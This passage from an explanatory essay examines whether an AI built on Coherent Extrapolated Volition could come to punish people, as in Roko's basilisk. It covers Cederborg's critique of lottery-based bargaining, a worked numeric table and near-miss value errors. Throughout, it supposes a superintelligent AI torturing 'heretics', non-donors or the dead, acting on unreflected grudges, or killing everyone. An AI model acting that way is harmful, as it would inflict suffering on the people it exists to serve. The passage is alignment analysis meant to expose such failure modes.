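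Some people have held this view after much thought. The philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. The execution couldn't deter anybody, because the society was about to end. Ordinary people sometimes seem to feel the same way. German courts have convicted former concentration camp staff in their nineties, who were no longer a danger to anyone, and many people thought this was right. But the trials also had other purposes, such as establishing what had happened, so support for them can't show how many people want punishment for its own sake.

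A few examples also can't show how many people would still want punishment after the kind of reflection CEV requires. Yudkowsky thought that most people probably wish to be better than they are, but he based this on intuition and called it "worthless reasoning". Even if he is right, people may disagree about whether being better means being more merciful.

Moral opinions change. Yudkowsky gives the example of slavery, which once seemed normal to many people. Crowds used to watch executions, and most people would now find that repellent. But many people who would never torture a murderer still think he should go to prison, even if he is no longer dangerous. An AI that took its values from them might keep some punishment but, unlike the basilisk, not torture anyone.

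Yudkowsky was more worried that people might not care what happened to others. He imagined only 20 per cent of humanity turning out to be kind. The other 80 per cent wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, but they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV.

Arbital proposes a check for this case. The AI would first work out what everyone's extrapolated wishes recommended, then check whether the project's contributors would approve, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If they wouldn't, it would repeat the process without the parts of people's wishes that would use unlimited power with no concern for others. If the contributors would still object, it would shut down. This gives contributors a privilege that others lack, but they could only accept or reject a result, so they couldn't use the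 vote to demand punishment for people who hadn't helped.

### Bargaining with people who want to hurt others

The AI also needs a way to combine the wishes of people who disagree. Arbital's page suggests a parliament, adapting a method Bostrom proposed for someone unsure which moral theory is right. A delegate represents each person's extrapolated wishes and bargains with the other delegates. For example, a minority that cares a lot about animals could use most of its influence to protect them from a majority that cares only a little about eating them.

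In Bostrom's version, the delegates bargain as though a lottery would decide the outcome, with each vote equally likely to win, although no lottery takes place. If they knew that the majority would win, 51 per cent of them could ignore everyone else. The imaginary lottery gives even one delegate in 100 something to bargain with.

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this version gives the most power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They would accept a lesser punishment for the heretics if they could be sure it would happen.

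Suppose there are 99 heretics and one fanatic. Each heretic values a good future at 1 and no future at all at 0. The fanatic wants to put them all in a hell that each of them values at −100. The heretics' delegates treat this as a 1 per cent risk, so for each heretic the imaginary lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The lottery is slightly worse for the heretics than getting nothing, so they would rather give the fanatic the whole future than face it. If he wants a worse hell, they will concede even more.

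| Value of the fanatic's hell to each heretic | Value of the imaginary lottery | The most the heretics would concede |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | About 11% of the good future |
| −100 | −0.01 | The whole good future |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | The whole good future, and a certain punishment of −9 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | The whole good future, and a certain punishment of −99 |

In the third row, suppose the fanatic would settle for a guaranteed punishment of −5. Both sides then prefer any punishment between −5 and −9 to the lottery, so they agree on one, and all 100 delegates vote for it. The AI tortures the heretics even though their delegates did the best they could under the rules. In an ordinary vote, the fanatic would have lost 99 to 1.

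A reader of Cederborg's post objected that there may be a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If nothing could be worse than −100, the heretics would never accept a certain punishment of −50 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of −100. Cederborg agreed that he would be wrong if the lesser punishment were close to the limit, but he expected that a superintelligence could invent something far worse than any punishment a human could understand. Even with a limit of −100, the heretics would give up the whole good future.

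Another reader guessed that nobody would want eternal torture for others after thinking it through, and said true fanatics are rare. Their rarity does help, because if only one person in 1,000 were a fanatic, hell would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as the good future would be good before the others would give up everything. But Cederborg replied that his argument doesn't depend on religion, and that whoever still most wanted to hurt others after reflection would gain the most influence.

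Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital's page, agreeing that the bargaining shouldn't start from a random choice of dictator. He said that anyone who couldn't reliably see this, possibly including himself, wasn't clever enough to implement CEV. Cederborg thinks the random-dictator version is now unlikely ever to be built.

Returning to majority rule would create a different danger. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers an AI that always chooses an option if it would beat every other option in a two-way vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. The AI would do so, however strongly the 49 per cent objected.

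Cederborg suggests that the AI should ignore any wish about what happens to a person unless the wish comes from concern for that person's welfare or that person would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the fanatic's wish, and the heretics would have no reason to bargain with him. The rule would also protect the man who bought a boat instead of donating. But it would stop the AI from considering a widow's wish to see her husband's murderer suffer, unless the murderer approved. Anyone who thinks that murderers deserve to suffer might reject the rule.

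### Would it punish people for not helping?

If an AI punished people because it thought they deserved it, most of the objections to the basilisk wouldn't apply. Punishment in 2060 can't affect donations in 2045, but the AI wouldn't be trying to affect them. An empty threat wouldn't satisfy it either, because it would want the suffering itself.

Being able to restore the dead wouldn't remove this motive. If a man stabs his neighbour and surgeons save her life, people still think he should go to prison. They might feel the same about a murderer whose victim came back to life 50 years later. Restoration would also give the AI more people to punish, such as tyrants who had died unpunished.

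The dead would still be safe from punishment if copies of them aren't the same people. An AI that cared about what people deserved would then have no reason to punish a tyrant's copy for the tyrant's crimes.

But an AI that punished people because they deserved it would have little reason to single out those who hadn't helped to build it. It would presumably start with murderers and torturers. It would also be more likely to blame people who had recklessly built dangerous AI systems than a man who bought a boat. Most people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer also think the punishment should fit the offence, so it is hard to see how buying a boat could deserve even a year of torture.

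The AI would also get its values mainly from people who hadn't helped. If keeping one's money were enough to deserve torture, nearly everyone alive would deserve it, and they probably wouldn't want the AI to act on that. Roko's punishment applies only to those who knew about the danger, though, so other people could support it safely. They might resent a man who understood the danger and did nothing, as they would resent a passer-by who let a child drown. But for the AI to torture him on their behalf, they would have to want that even after learning about his life and his reasons.

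The donors are the people most likely to want others punished. In reply to comments on his post, Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd wants animals to stop suffering. Jeff says he wants the same, but he assumes that other people would agree with him if they knew the facts. When he discovers that they know the facts and still want to eat meat, he wants them punished. A donor who had given up everything might likewise come to want punishment for people who had understood the danger and kept their money.

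Punishment for its own sake comes closest to Roko's argument here. If the AI used the imaginary lottery, a few donors like Jeff could have far more influence than their numbers justified. Without the lottery, they would have to persuade people who mostly hadn't donated themselves.

People who had died before the launch would have less protection. Arbital's page proposes counting only the wishes of the living, partly because that is a simple rule for everyone to agree on. The living could choose to give the dead a say. Until they did, a blogger who died in 2055 would have no delegate when the AI decided in 2060 what to do with him.

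### Values that are almost right

An AI might also be cruel because its builders made a mistake. Yudkowsky warns against giving an AI a short list of moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives. If there were 245 and the builders copied roughly the first ten, the AI would ignore the rest whenever they conflicted with its goals. It might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom, as the robots do in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*.

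CEV is supposed to avoid this by taking all the AI's drives from people, but it could go wrong too. Suppose the builders get everything right except the part that considers what kind of people we wish we were. The AI would then give Fred more knowledge and more time to think, but leave his hatred of Steve unchanged. It might conclude that he wanted Steve dead and hadn't had a good plan. If it made the same mistake with everyone, it might act on millions of grudges that the people holding them would have been ashamed of.

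Most mistakes in designing an AI probably wouldn't lead to torture. Yudkowsky expected a badly designed AI to kill everyone while pursuing something pointless, such as filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Such an AI would have no reason to keep people alive to suffer. Lasting cruelty is more likely from an AI that cares about people in nearly the right way. For example, it might have learned that wrongdoers deserve punishment but not that punishment should end.

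A near miss of this kind could be worse than extinction, which is a good reason to be careful when building an AI. But the AI would be torturing people because part of benevolence was missing, not because it was benevolent. Its builders would have fixed the mistake if they had noticed it in time. Giving the builders more money wouldn't necessarily protect a donor, since an AI with the wrong idea of what people deserve might punish him as readily as it would punish the man with the boat.
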